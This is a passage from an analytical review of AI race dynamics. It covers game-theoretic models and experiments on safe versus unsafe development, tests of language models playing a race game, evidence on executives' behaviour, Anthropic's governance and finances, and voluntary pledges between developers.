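*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing to complete a fixed number of rounds of work. A safe developer pays 1 each round, while an unsafe one pays nothing and works 1.5 times as fast. They share a benefit of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. But an unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If outsiders discover in any round that it is cutting corners, it also earns nothing for that round.

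Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In the model, developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, and which strategy becomes most common depends on how long the race lasts. The table uses the model's formulas with a 60 per cent risk of a setback and a 10 per cent chance of discovery each round.

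| One developer's average payoff per round | Race of 100 rounds | Race of 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 51.0 | 1.01 |
| Unsafe alone | 60.9 | 0.87 |
| Safe alone | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Both unsafe | 30.8 | 0.80 |

In the short race, the prize is worth 100 per round of work, which outweighs almost everything else. Each developer does best by cutting corners whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both were safe, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. In the long race, the prize adds almost nothing per round, and the gains from speed are too small to justify the risk of losing everything, so each developer does best by being safe whatever the other does. So in the simulations, unsafe developers take over the short race, while safe and conditionally safe ones take over the long race.

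The risk of a setback from cutting corners also matters. In a short race, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if this risk is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of an unsafe developer, but safety spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of 1.5, these cutoffs are 33 and 78 per cent, and Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. Safety becomes risk-dominant at the upper cutoff, as it does at r = 2/11 in the two-developer example. Within the zone, the game is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67 per cent. Between 67 and 78 per cent, it is an assurance game in which racing is still risk-dominant, as in the two-developer example at r = 0.12. The zone grows with the number of developers, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them cuts corners and wins.

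Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, for instance in long races where setbacks are unlikely. This conclusion deserves little weight for frontier AI, because they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to everyone else.

The model also assumes that any developer may compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds much less unsafe development when a few developers have far more connections than the rest. That pattern may describe the wider technology industry, but the few companies at the frontier all compete with one another, so the original assumption probably fits them better.

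### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the model into a game in which each participant played a company racing against one other participant. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, of whom 44 per cent were from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland.

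In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

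Only the winner then faced a possible setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent cap, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing those earnings.

| Average earnings in points | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
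|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

For players who stick to one choice, the 10 per cent cap creates no dilemma, because two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. The higher caps create assurance games. The confidence threshold for choosing Safe is 0.68 under the 60 per cent cap and 0.03 under the 90 per cent cap. Raising the cap from 60 to 90 per cent should therefore have made Safe much more attractive.

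The higher cap made no detectable difference to how often people chose Safe. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time under both caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that people would choose Safe more often under the higher cap. They had also predicted a relationship between people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, and how often people chose Unsafe, but they found none.

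One possible reason the cap mattered so little is that players can mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Suppose that, under the 90 per cent cap, a player chooses Unsafe in one of nine rounds against a rival who always chooses Safe. The player wins by half a step, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and earns about 99 points on average instead of 59. Both players have this incentive, and each can respond to the other's small lead by taking another risk.

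Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent cap after seeing the first results. People chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time under it, significantly more often than under either of the other caps. But the difference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for age, sex, nationality and risk preference. The groups also took part at different times, and 69 per cent of those under the 10 per cent cap were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent under the 60 per cent cap. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

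### Did players copy their rivals or fear falling behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions were not supported, so they searched the data for other patterns. The clearest is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient is about 0.6, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have a 65 per cent chance after the rival chose Unsafe. This resembles conditional cooperation in public goods games, although here each player responds to a single rival's last move.

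That coefficient applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves, because the analysis includes interaction terms that let the effect of the rival's choice depend on the player's own last choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of the rival's Unsafe choice is larger, multiplying the odds by about 2.7, but the difference between the two groups isn't quite significant.

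The size of the effect also depends on the statistical model. The researchers' planned analysis allows for some pairs being more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout the race. It gives a coefficient of 0.28, which corresponds to an increase in the odds by a factor of only 1.3 and falls just short of significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs, although a pair could have become unusually unsafe because its members copied each other early on.

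The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The table shows how the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe change when a player is one full step further ahead. A player gains one step by choosing Unsafe twice while the rival chooses Safe.

| Choices in the previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 0.92 |
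| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | 1.23 |

Players who had just chosen Safe became more cautious when ahead and less cautious when behind, as expected if they feared falling behind. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is the opposite. Even the estimate for two Safe players is only just significant, and it loses significance if the analysis omits the player's first-round choice. A simpler analysis without interaction terms shows no clear effect of position.

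People who opened with Unsafe also had about 24 per cent higher odds of choosing it later, though this too falls short of statistical significance in the fullest analysis. If the pattern is real, it could come from people's habits as well as from the course of the race, because someone inclined to take chances will tend to do so in every round.

### A model with four strategies

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, in which a player starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. When players reliably imitate whoever earns more, always choosing Unsafe is the most common strategy under the 10 per cent cap. The new strategy is most common at 60 per cent, and the conditionally safe one at 90 per cent.

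A conditionally safe player does well under the 90 per cent cap partly because the game lets a player avoid setbacks by staying just behind a reckless rival. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, the conditionally safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. Over nine rounds this player earns 16.6 points and never faces a setback, while two players who always choose Unsafe average 6.8 points each. Staying behind would not protect AI developers if the winner's system caused a catastrophe.

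If players reliably imitate higher-earning strategies, the model predicts Unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time under the 60 per cent cap and 2 per cent under the 90 per cent cap. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time under both caps. The model roughly matches the data only when imitation is so unreliable that players choose a strategy earning 10 points more just 52 per cent of the time. Much of that fit comes from random behaviour, so it is poor evidence that people follow these four strategies.

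### What the game leaves out

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their race is short and simple, and that their main findings came from analyses they hadn't planned. They also warn against treating the link between one player's move and the next as cause and effect, since both depend on everything that happened earlier. Every participant faced a rival under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. Their suggestion that policy should reduce competitive pressure may be right, but it needs other evidence.

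The risk is also private, so a reckless player can lose a few pounds but can't harm the rival or anyone else. Sharing the risk might make people more careful, because many dislike hurting others. It would also remove the protection a losing player now has. If one setback wiped out both players' earnings, the confidence threshold for players who stick to one choice would rise slightly under the 60 per cent cap, from 0.68 to 0.71. If two Unsafe players each ran their own risk of a setback that hit both, the threshold would fall to 0.46. The two-developer example has the same uncertainty, because much depends on whether only the winner's AI is dangerous.

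Players couldn't talk, make an agreement or punish each other, so the experiment is a poor guide to what an agreement could achieve. Conversation might help less here than it did in Khan's experiment, because the prize rewards even a tiny lead. But the lack of conversation probably makes cooperation look harder than it would be for developers.

Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding transparency, commitments, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to the game. So far, the evidence on how these measures would affect an AI race comes mainly from theory. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms in a large enough market race even though they expect success to leave them worse off on average. Letting firms commit themselves or limiting their resources can improve the outcome, but only in some settings.

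### Language models in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the race with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, written with Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026). At each turn, a model received a description of the game and the state of the race, and replied Safe or Unsafe.

Pham and colleagues first tested comprehension, because a model can give a sensible-looking reply without understanding the game. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model, hundreds of questions about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. It was much less accurate on the current state of the race (37 per cent) and the expected payoff (17 per cent). When they gave it the result of the arithmetic, its overall accuracy rose from 52 to 76 per cent.

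The model's choices also changed with the wording of the game, even when the rules stayed the same. In one test, the researchers told the same game through different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Some stories changed how often the model chose Unsafe, by as much as 34 percentage points, when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The model had also failed a comprehension check for this version, so its choices there are weak evidence about strategy.

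Only Qwen took the full comprehension test, while the main comparison with people used seven other models. Several of these are more capable than Qwen and may have understood the game better, but the audit doesn't show whether they did. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
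| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level of risk, while the Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is close to the best policy for a pair of identical players, because two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones only at the 10 per cent cap. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe in 22 per cent of the first five rounds. Its rival's last move was the best predictor of its choices, as it was for people.

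Models and people differed more in how they opened their races than in their average rates. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds of all the races into 11 common patterns, and people produced all 11. Claude Opus 5 produced only two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but more than half of its races fitted none of the patterns. A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model would therefore lack much of the variety that makes rivals hard to predict.

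Changing the description of the executive in charge from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks, however, had almost no relation to their choices. Pham and colleagues also wrote descriptions in which the executive believes either that rival companies do best through mutual restraint or that they succeed only at each other's expense. They report no results for these, so the experiment doesn't show whether expecting a cooperative rival makes a model more cooperative.

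*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests other games and finds that models from different companies play similarly in competitive games but differ in how much they cooperate. The most advanced models completed only one trial in each condition, so the estimates for each of these models are imprecise.

These results are weak evidence about executives. A sentence in a prompt can change a model's choices from nearly always safe to nearly always unsafe, but executives' records, investors and colleagues limit how much a new description of the job could change their decisions. The results would matter more directly if developers let AI systems negotiate with rivals for them. Whether an agreement held might then depend partly on which models the developers chose and how they worded the instructions.

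### Race exercises around a table

Simulation exercises give up experimental control in exchange for more realistic choices. Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, usually has four teams, which play governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours, and its creators find it more instructive in person than online. They tried to make it much shorter, but that didn't work.

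The length of these exercises gives players time to form and revise plans, which a choice between two buttons doesn't allow. They can reveal misunderstandings or possible deals that a simpler game leaves out. They can't show how often a pause would hold, because each group plays a different game and nobody knows what the same players would have done under other rules. Players may also take risks with an imaginary company that they would not take with a real one.

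Some larger exercises with experts have covered topics other than cooperation between developers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Participants considered how the United States should prepare for and respond to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Officials may learn a lot about emergency planning from these exercises, but the exercises don't test whether rival companies would have slowed down to prevent the pandemic.

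## Do executives behave like laboratory subjects?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or paid volunteers. Applying the results to AI developers means assuming that executives have similar motives, reason in similar ways and respond to billions of dollars much as students respond to a few. It also means assuming that a company chooses as one person would. There is evidence on each assumption, though very little of it comes from AI companies.

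### Trust and fairness among experienced people

People who run companies might be more selfish than students. Fehr and List (2004) tested this in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* with 76 chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee mills and 126 students. The first player in each pair could send up to 10 units of money to the second, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. The second player then decided how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player who foresaw this would send nothing.

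The executives sent 5.9 units on average, compared with 4.0 for the students, and returned a larger share of what they received. Each unit was worth $2 to an executive and 20 cents to a student, to allow for the difference in income. The executives were older, wealthier and more often male, so their jobs may not explain the gap. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that company leaders are unusually selfish.

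In a second version, the first player could threaten the second player with a fine of 4 units for returning less than requested.

| Share of the tripled money returned | Executives | Students |
|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 44% | 32% |
| Fine available but not threatened | 61% | 53% |
| Fine threatened | 33% | 35% |

Executives who made the threat ended with 10.0 units on average, and those who chose not to ended with 16.5. This is partly because those who made no threat had also sent more, but Fehr and List still find a large difference after allowing for that. Even so, 61 per cent of executives and 79 per cent of students made the threat.

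This complicates the case for announcing penalties in advance, because a rival may see the announcement as a sign of distrust. But the fine was so small that a selfish player would return at most 4 units to avoid it, while the average executive facing the threat had received almost 20. A penalty that is larger than the whole gain from cheating could work even on someone who resents it.

Experienced negotiators also care about fair shares. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) ran an ultimatum game over a $100 lottery prize with 102 American policy and business elites. The elites had an average of 21 years' experience and included former members of Congress and senior company strategists. On average, they offered $43 and refused anything below $31, while 132 students offered $39 and refused anything below $25.

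This wasn't because the elites failed to think ahead. They were more patient than the students and reasoned further in other games, and people with those traits generally demanded less. But elites with more years of experience demanded more. Age alone probably doesn't explain that difference, since LeVeck and colleagues found no strong link between age and demands among 1,007 online workers.

The students' cutoff implies an α (the weight on being behind) of 0.5, the same value as in the earlier fairness example. The elites' cutoff implies an α of about 0.82. If β (the weight on being ahead) stays at 0.4, the higher α raises the confidence threshold in the two-developer example from 0.49 to 0.56 at r = 0.20, and from 0.66 to 0.72 at r = 0.12, so leaders like these would need somewhat more confidence in a rival before pausing. These numbers are rough because only 27 of the elites worked for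 companies and nobody measured their β.

The other player's identity also matters. *How Do Politicians Bargain?* reports a strong partisan bias in an ultimatum game with 1,100 sitting politicians in five countries. The coffee executives didn't know who their partners were, whereas AI executives know which competitor they are dealing with.

### Better reasoning, too much confidence

The 20 chief executives in Camerer and colleagues' guessing-game data reasoned no further than students, but portfolio managers reasoned further. LeVeck and colleagues used a larger sample and six guessing games. The elites in their sample were 29 percentage points less likely than students to choose at random, 20 points more likely to think one step ahead and 9 points more likely to think two steps ahead.

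Developers have months and large staffs to think a decision through, so they probably reason better than laboratory subjects playing a quick game. In the two-developer example, an extra step of reasoning changes nothing, but choosing at random less often makes pausing more common at r = 0.20 and less common at r = 0.12.

Executives do worse at judging how much they know. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from chief financial officers over ten years. Each forecast included a range that should have contained the actual return 80 per cent of the time, but the ranges did so only 36 per cent of the time.

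A developer this sure of itself would undervalue testing. Suppose its rival is pausing, and the developer's leader feels certain that r is 0.08. Building then looks worth 0.2, and a test seems pointless. A more careful leader thinks r is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.14. The average is the same, but this leader would test first and build only if r turned out to be 0.02, for an expected value of 0.4.

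Confidence in one's own company is a separate problem. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate identified overconfident chief executives partly by whether they kept too much of their own wealth in their company, such as by holding stock options they should have cashed in. These executives had 65 per cent higher odds of buying another company than other chief executives did, and investors reacted worse to their deals.

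In an AI race, the equivalent mistake would be to overrate one's chance of winning. If two equal developers each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, the threshold for pausing rises from 0.44 to 0.53 at r = 0.20, and from 0.81 to 0.86 at r = 0.12. Students playing for tokens have little reason to make this mistake. Founders who have bet their careers on beating larger rivals are probably more prone to it than most executives.

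### Do larger stakes change behaviour?

Raising the sum in an ultimatum game severalfold usually changes little, but very large increases seem to matter. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the game in Indian villages with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees and encouraged proposers to make low offers. As the sum grew, rejections of equally unfair offers fell almost to zero. This fits Rabin's model, in which large payoffs outweigh fairness, better than Fehr and Schmidt's, in which only proportions matter.

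If concern for fairness fades at very high stakes, the thresholds move back towards those of purely selfish developers. With the elites' estimated α, the threshold at r = 0.20 falls from 0.56 to 0.44, so pausing becomes easier where the danger is greater. At r = 0.12, where the danger is only just great enough to make restraint worthwhile, the threshold rises from 0.72 to 0.81 and pausing becomes harder.

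The British television show *Golden Balls* was a rare test of cooperation for large sums. Two contestants each chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. In *Split or Steal?* (2012), van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler found that 53 per cent of contestants chose to split, with jackpots averaging over $20,000. Contestants cooperated more when a jackpot was small by the show's standards, even if it was a lot of money in ordinary life.

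That comparison may be the most relevant to AI, because executives could likewise come to see a billion-dollar concession as small next to the prize for winning. But the show tests only greed, because a contestant facing a stealer gets nothing either way, whereas a developer that pauses while its rival races is worse off than if it had raced too. The study also found little sign of conditional cooperation, since contestants were no more likely to split when their opponent seemed likely to. Contestants met only once, in front of an audience, so this doesn't overturn the evidence from public goods games, but it is a reason not to assume that people match each other's cooperation as closely when a fortune is at stake.

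AI leaders' personal stakes are larger still. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A one-dollar change in the share price is worth about $240 million to each of them, or about $48 million after the gifts. No experiment has stakes near this size, or near the loss they would face if their own technology caused a catastrophe.

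### Groups are more competitive than individuals

Companies make large decisions through executives, boards and committees, and groups play these games differently from individuals. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012) reviewed about 25 years of experiments with prisoner's dilemmas, trust games, ultimatum games and others in *Are groups more rational than individuals?* Groups fairly consistently came closer than individuals to the selfish, rational player of standard theory.

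*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons and found that groups generally compete more with each other than individuals do. It attributes this to more greed and more fear, the same two incentives that Clifton uses to distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance game. More greed does the most harm when r is near or below 0.10. More fear can also ruin a pause at r = 0.20, where both developers would gladly stop if they trusted each other. Most of these groups consisted of a few students who had just met, so a board with expert advice and a long relationship with its rivals may be less fearful.

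A developer's rules for reaching a decision can matter as much as the people who make it. Suppose three people at a developer would each independently want to stop a risky launch 40 per cent of the time. The developer pauses 78 per cent of the time if any one of them can stop the launch, but 6 per cent of the time if all three must agree to stop it. A rival at r = 0.20 should pause in the first case and build in the second. Colleagues who talk to each other don't decide independently, which would narrow the gap.

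According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and an outside trust must also approve the risk report when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' AI poses anyway. This argument is the "cancellation effect" from the two-developer example, so the policy puts an extra check on the reasoning most likely to sustain a race. Sharma asks how the company would settle a disagreement between these bodies, and whether the safeguards would hold if it missed a revenue target.

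### Investors and staff

Anthropic went public in November 2026, but its new shareholders can't vote its leaders out for slowing down. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, a single share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and the trust elects a majority of the board. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also used the filing to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning should make a costly delay easier to defend to them.

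Anthropic probably feels more pressure from bills it must pay whether or not it releases a model than from shareholders' votes. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts all of the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so losing a full quarter's sales would use up only about an eighth of its cash. Anthropic could afford to delay one model by three months, but a pause of several years would be much harder to pay for.

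Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A conditional cooperator would behave this way, but a company that never expected the others to agree could adopt the same policy without expecting to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, and points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. The decision not to delay is weak evidence about motives, because a developer that wants everyone to pause but expects to race if they don't also needs money.

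Employees could push the other way. In July 2026, staff at several AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It had 1,171 signatures at one count, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by early August. According to an early tally quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 9.8 per cent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division, based on LinkedIn headcounts.

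The letter is poor evidence of pressure from below, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also asks the government to act, not the signatories' employers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed to create common knowledge that coordination may be needed, and that may be the letter's main value. Every developer can now see that senior people at its rivals share the worry, and knows that the rivals can see this too.

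An earlier letter asked more of employers. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 employees of the two companies backed the limits that Anthropic, a competitor, had set on military use of its AI. The number later approached a thousand, but both companies were reportedly still negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. It is therefore unclear whether employees who support a rival's restraint can make their own employer match it.

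For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, though people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Anthropic replied that it may hold back even when that is costly, and said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

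### Which findings carry over?

Fairness and reciprocity carry over best from students to executives, since experienced people showed at least as much of both, although very large stakes may weaken them. Limited reasoning also carries over, in a milder form. The exact rates are much less reliable. For example, the slope of the students' average table was 42.5 per cent, but this is not a good prediction of how much of a rival's safety testing a developer would match. Antisocial punishment, also measured among students, may well be more common between competing companies.

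Experiments with individuals probably make unenforced restraint between AI developers look easier than it is. Overconfidence, group decisions and the size of the prize all push developers towards racing at moderate levels of risk. The trusting coffee executives weren't in a race, and participants in the AI race experiment chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even though each decided alone and only a few pounds were at stake.

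Laboratory experiments may, however, underestimate how well cooperation lasts when companies have time to organise their agreements. Members of a cartel can hire inspectors, explain a suspicious result at a meeting and renegotiate terms that have stopped working, but anonymous strangers in a laboratory can't.

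## Voluntary pledges and promises conditional on rivals

A developer can promise to hold back without waiting for an inspector, a contract or a law. How well the promise works depends largely on how the developer makes it conditional on what rivals do.

An unconditional pledge commits a developer to pause regardless of what its rivals do. With a lapse clause, the developer pauses at once but may resume if rivals don't match it. A threshold pledge takes effect only when enough rivals have made the same pledge. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 countries producing at least 55 per cent of emissions had joined. A developer can also promise to stop competing and help a rival that is close to winning. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general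 intelligence first. It suggested that this might apply when the project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

### What each promise does in the two-developer example

An unconditional pledge helps by removing the rival's fear of being left behind. A rival that believes the pledge does best to pause too at r = 0.12 or r = 0.20. At r = 0.05 it builds anyway, and the pledger gets −1.4 instead of the −0.45 it would have got by racing. If the developers would otherwise race, pledging is worthwhile when the chance that the rival responds by pausing is above (1 − r)/(1 + 8r), which is 45 per cent at r = 0.12 and 31 per cent at r = 0.20. But at r = 0.12 the rival will pause only if it is more than 81 per cent sure that the pledger will keep its word.

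A lapse clause limits what the pledger can lose. At r = 0.05, a developer that pauses alone does 0.95 worse in each generation than one that races. With a lapse clause, it suffers this loss only once and then resumes building.

Under a threshold pledge, both developers pause if both sign, and nothing changes if only one does. Signing therefore can't make a developer worse off, even at r = 0.05, as long as signatures are binding. If they aren't, the developers face the original prisoner's dilemma again as soon as the pledge takes effect.

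When there are more than two developers, the number of signatures a pledge requires matters. If each of four developers signs with 90 per cent probability, a pledge that needs all four takes effect 66 per cent of the time, and one that needs three takes effect 95 per cent of the time. But needing only three has a serious drawback, because the fourth developer can keep building while the others pause. At r = 0.05, a developer that expects the other three to sign would rather stay out and build alone. At r = 0.20, three developers that pause while the fourth builds get −2.6 each, worse than the −2.2 they would get if all four raced.

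Helping a rival is the hardest promise to keep. Suppose both developers are building at r = 0.20, so each expects a payoff of −1.8. If one stops building and helps the other, halving the risk to 0.10, the winner's average payoff rises to 0, but the helper still gets −1.8. The helper gains only if the winner shares the prize. An equal split of their combined payoff would give each −0.9. The Charter left such terms to "case-by-case agreements".

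The table applies the four tests of stability to each promise.

| Promise | Partial matching | Mistakes | Misjudged beliefs | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause whatever rivals do | Gives rivals a fixed level to match | A slip weakens trust but triggers nothing | Calms a fearful rival that believes it | Resentment grows if rivals profit |
| Pause, but lapse if unmatched | Small shortfalls can end it | One slip can end it for everyone | One false suspicion can end it too | Limits how far a cheat can get ahead |
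| Pause once enough rivals sign | Holds if the terms are exact and binding | One missing signature can block it | Nobody has to trust a rival before signing | All start together, but may dispute the terms |
| Stop and help the leader | Half-hearted help may not reduce the danger | A wrong call could hand the race to a careless rival | Depends on judging a rival's progress and motives | Asks the helper to give up first place |

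OpenAI's Charter is weakest against misjudged beliefs. OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and people tend to judge such things in their own favour. The promise also can't apply while OpenAI believes it is ahead.

### What happens when people make pledges

Much of the evidence comes from experiments designed to model climate negotiations. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016), groups set a collective target, members pledged individual contributions, and then everyone chose what to give. The prospect of a review led people to set higher targets and make larger pledges but had little effect on how much they contributed. Ambitious pledges from AI developers are therefore weak evidence of what they will do, although companies may have more reason to keep their word than students in an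 experiment, because breaking it could lose them customers and staff.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an earlier experiment that shows when pledges can work. Groups had to contribute enough to avoid crossing a threshold beyond which everyone would suffer a large loss. Most groups avoided the threshold when they knew where it was, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only the range in which it lay. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm.

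The difference arises because an uncertain threshold turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose ten players each lose 15 if their group contributes fewer than 150 units, and each unit costs its contributor 1. If the group is one unit short, a player who contributes the last unit spends 1 to save 15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 1.5 to the group but only 0.15 to the contributor, which is less than the unit costs.

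Nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. Developers could agree on a threshold of their own, such as a score on a particular test, but they would have to create the penalty for crossing it themselves, because none would follow automatically.

AI developers also have to choose between a common rule and separate promises. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, had people with different costs and benefits negotiate contributions to a public good. Negotiating one commitment that applied equally to everyone produced more cooperation than negotiating individual commitments or a package tailored to each player. This held whether or not the agreement was enforceable, though enforcement helped the uniform commitment most. One likely reason is that a player who proposes a higher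 common standard also raises what everyone else must do. A leading developer and a lagging one that can't agree on what each should fairly give up might therefore do better with a crude equal rule than with a tailored one.

Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) tested a more flexible approach in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*. Each player could offer to contribute if at least a certain number of players did so in total. Groups that used these offers contributed more than groups making ordinary voluntary contributions. Suppose two developers will pause if at least two do, and two others will pause only if all four do. All four then pause. If one of the second pair withdraws, the other does too, but the first pair still pauses. Had all four insisted on full participation, a single withdrawal would have ended the pause. The experiment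 carried out the players' offers automatically, but AI developers have nothing equivalent.

### Do voluntary commitments beat punishing everyone?

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add pledges to the race model in which an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Before racing, two developers can agree to be safe. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment, but one that agrees and then acts unsafely may face a penalty that slows it down.

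The most successful strategy at intermediate levels of risk combines a conditional pledge with punishment. A developer using it acts safely if its rival also commits, acts unsafely if the rival refuses, and punishes a rival that breaks its commitment. Refusing gives the rival no advantage, because the developer won't act safely alone.

The result depends on how much punishing a cheat slows the punisher. In one case, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher stays ahead. In another, both lose 1, which stops the punisher while the cheat keeps moving. Developers that make false promises can then survive in the population. Even then, voluntary commitments lead to less unsafe development at intermediate risk than punishing every unsafe developer does.

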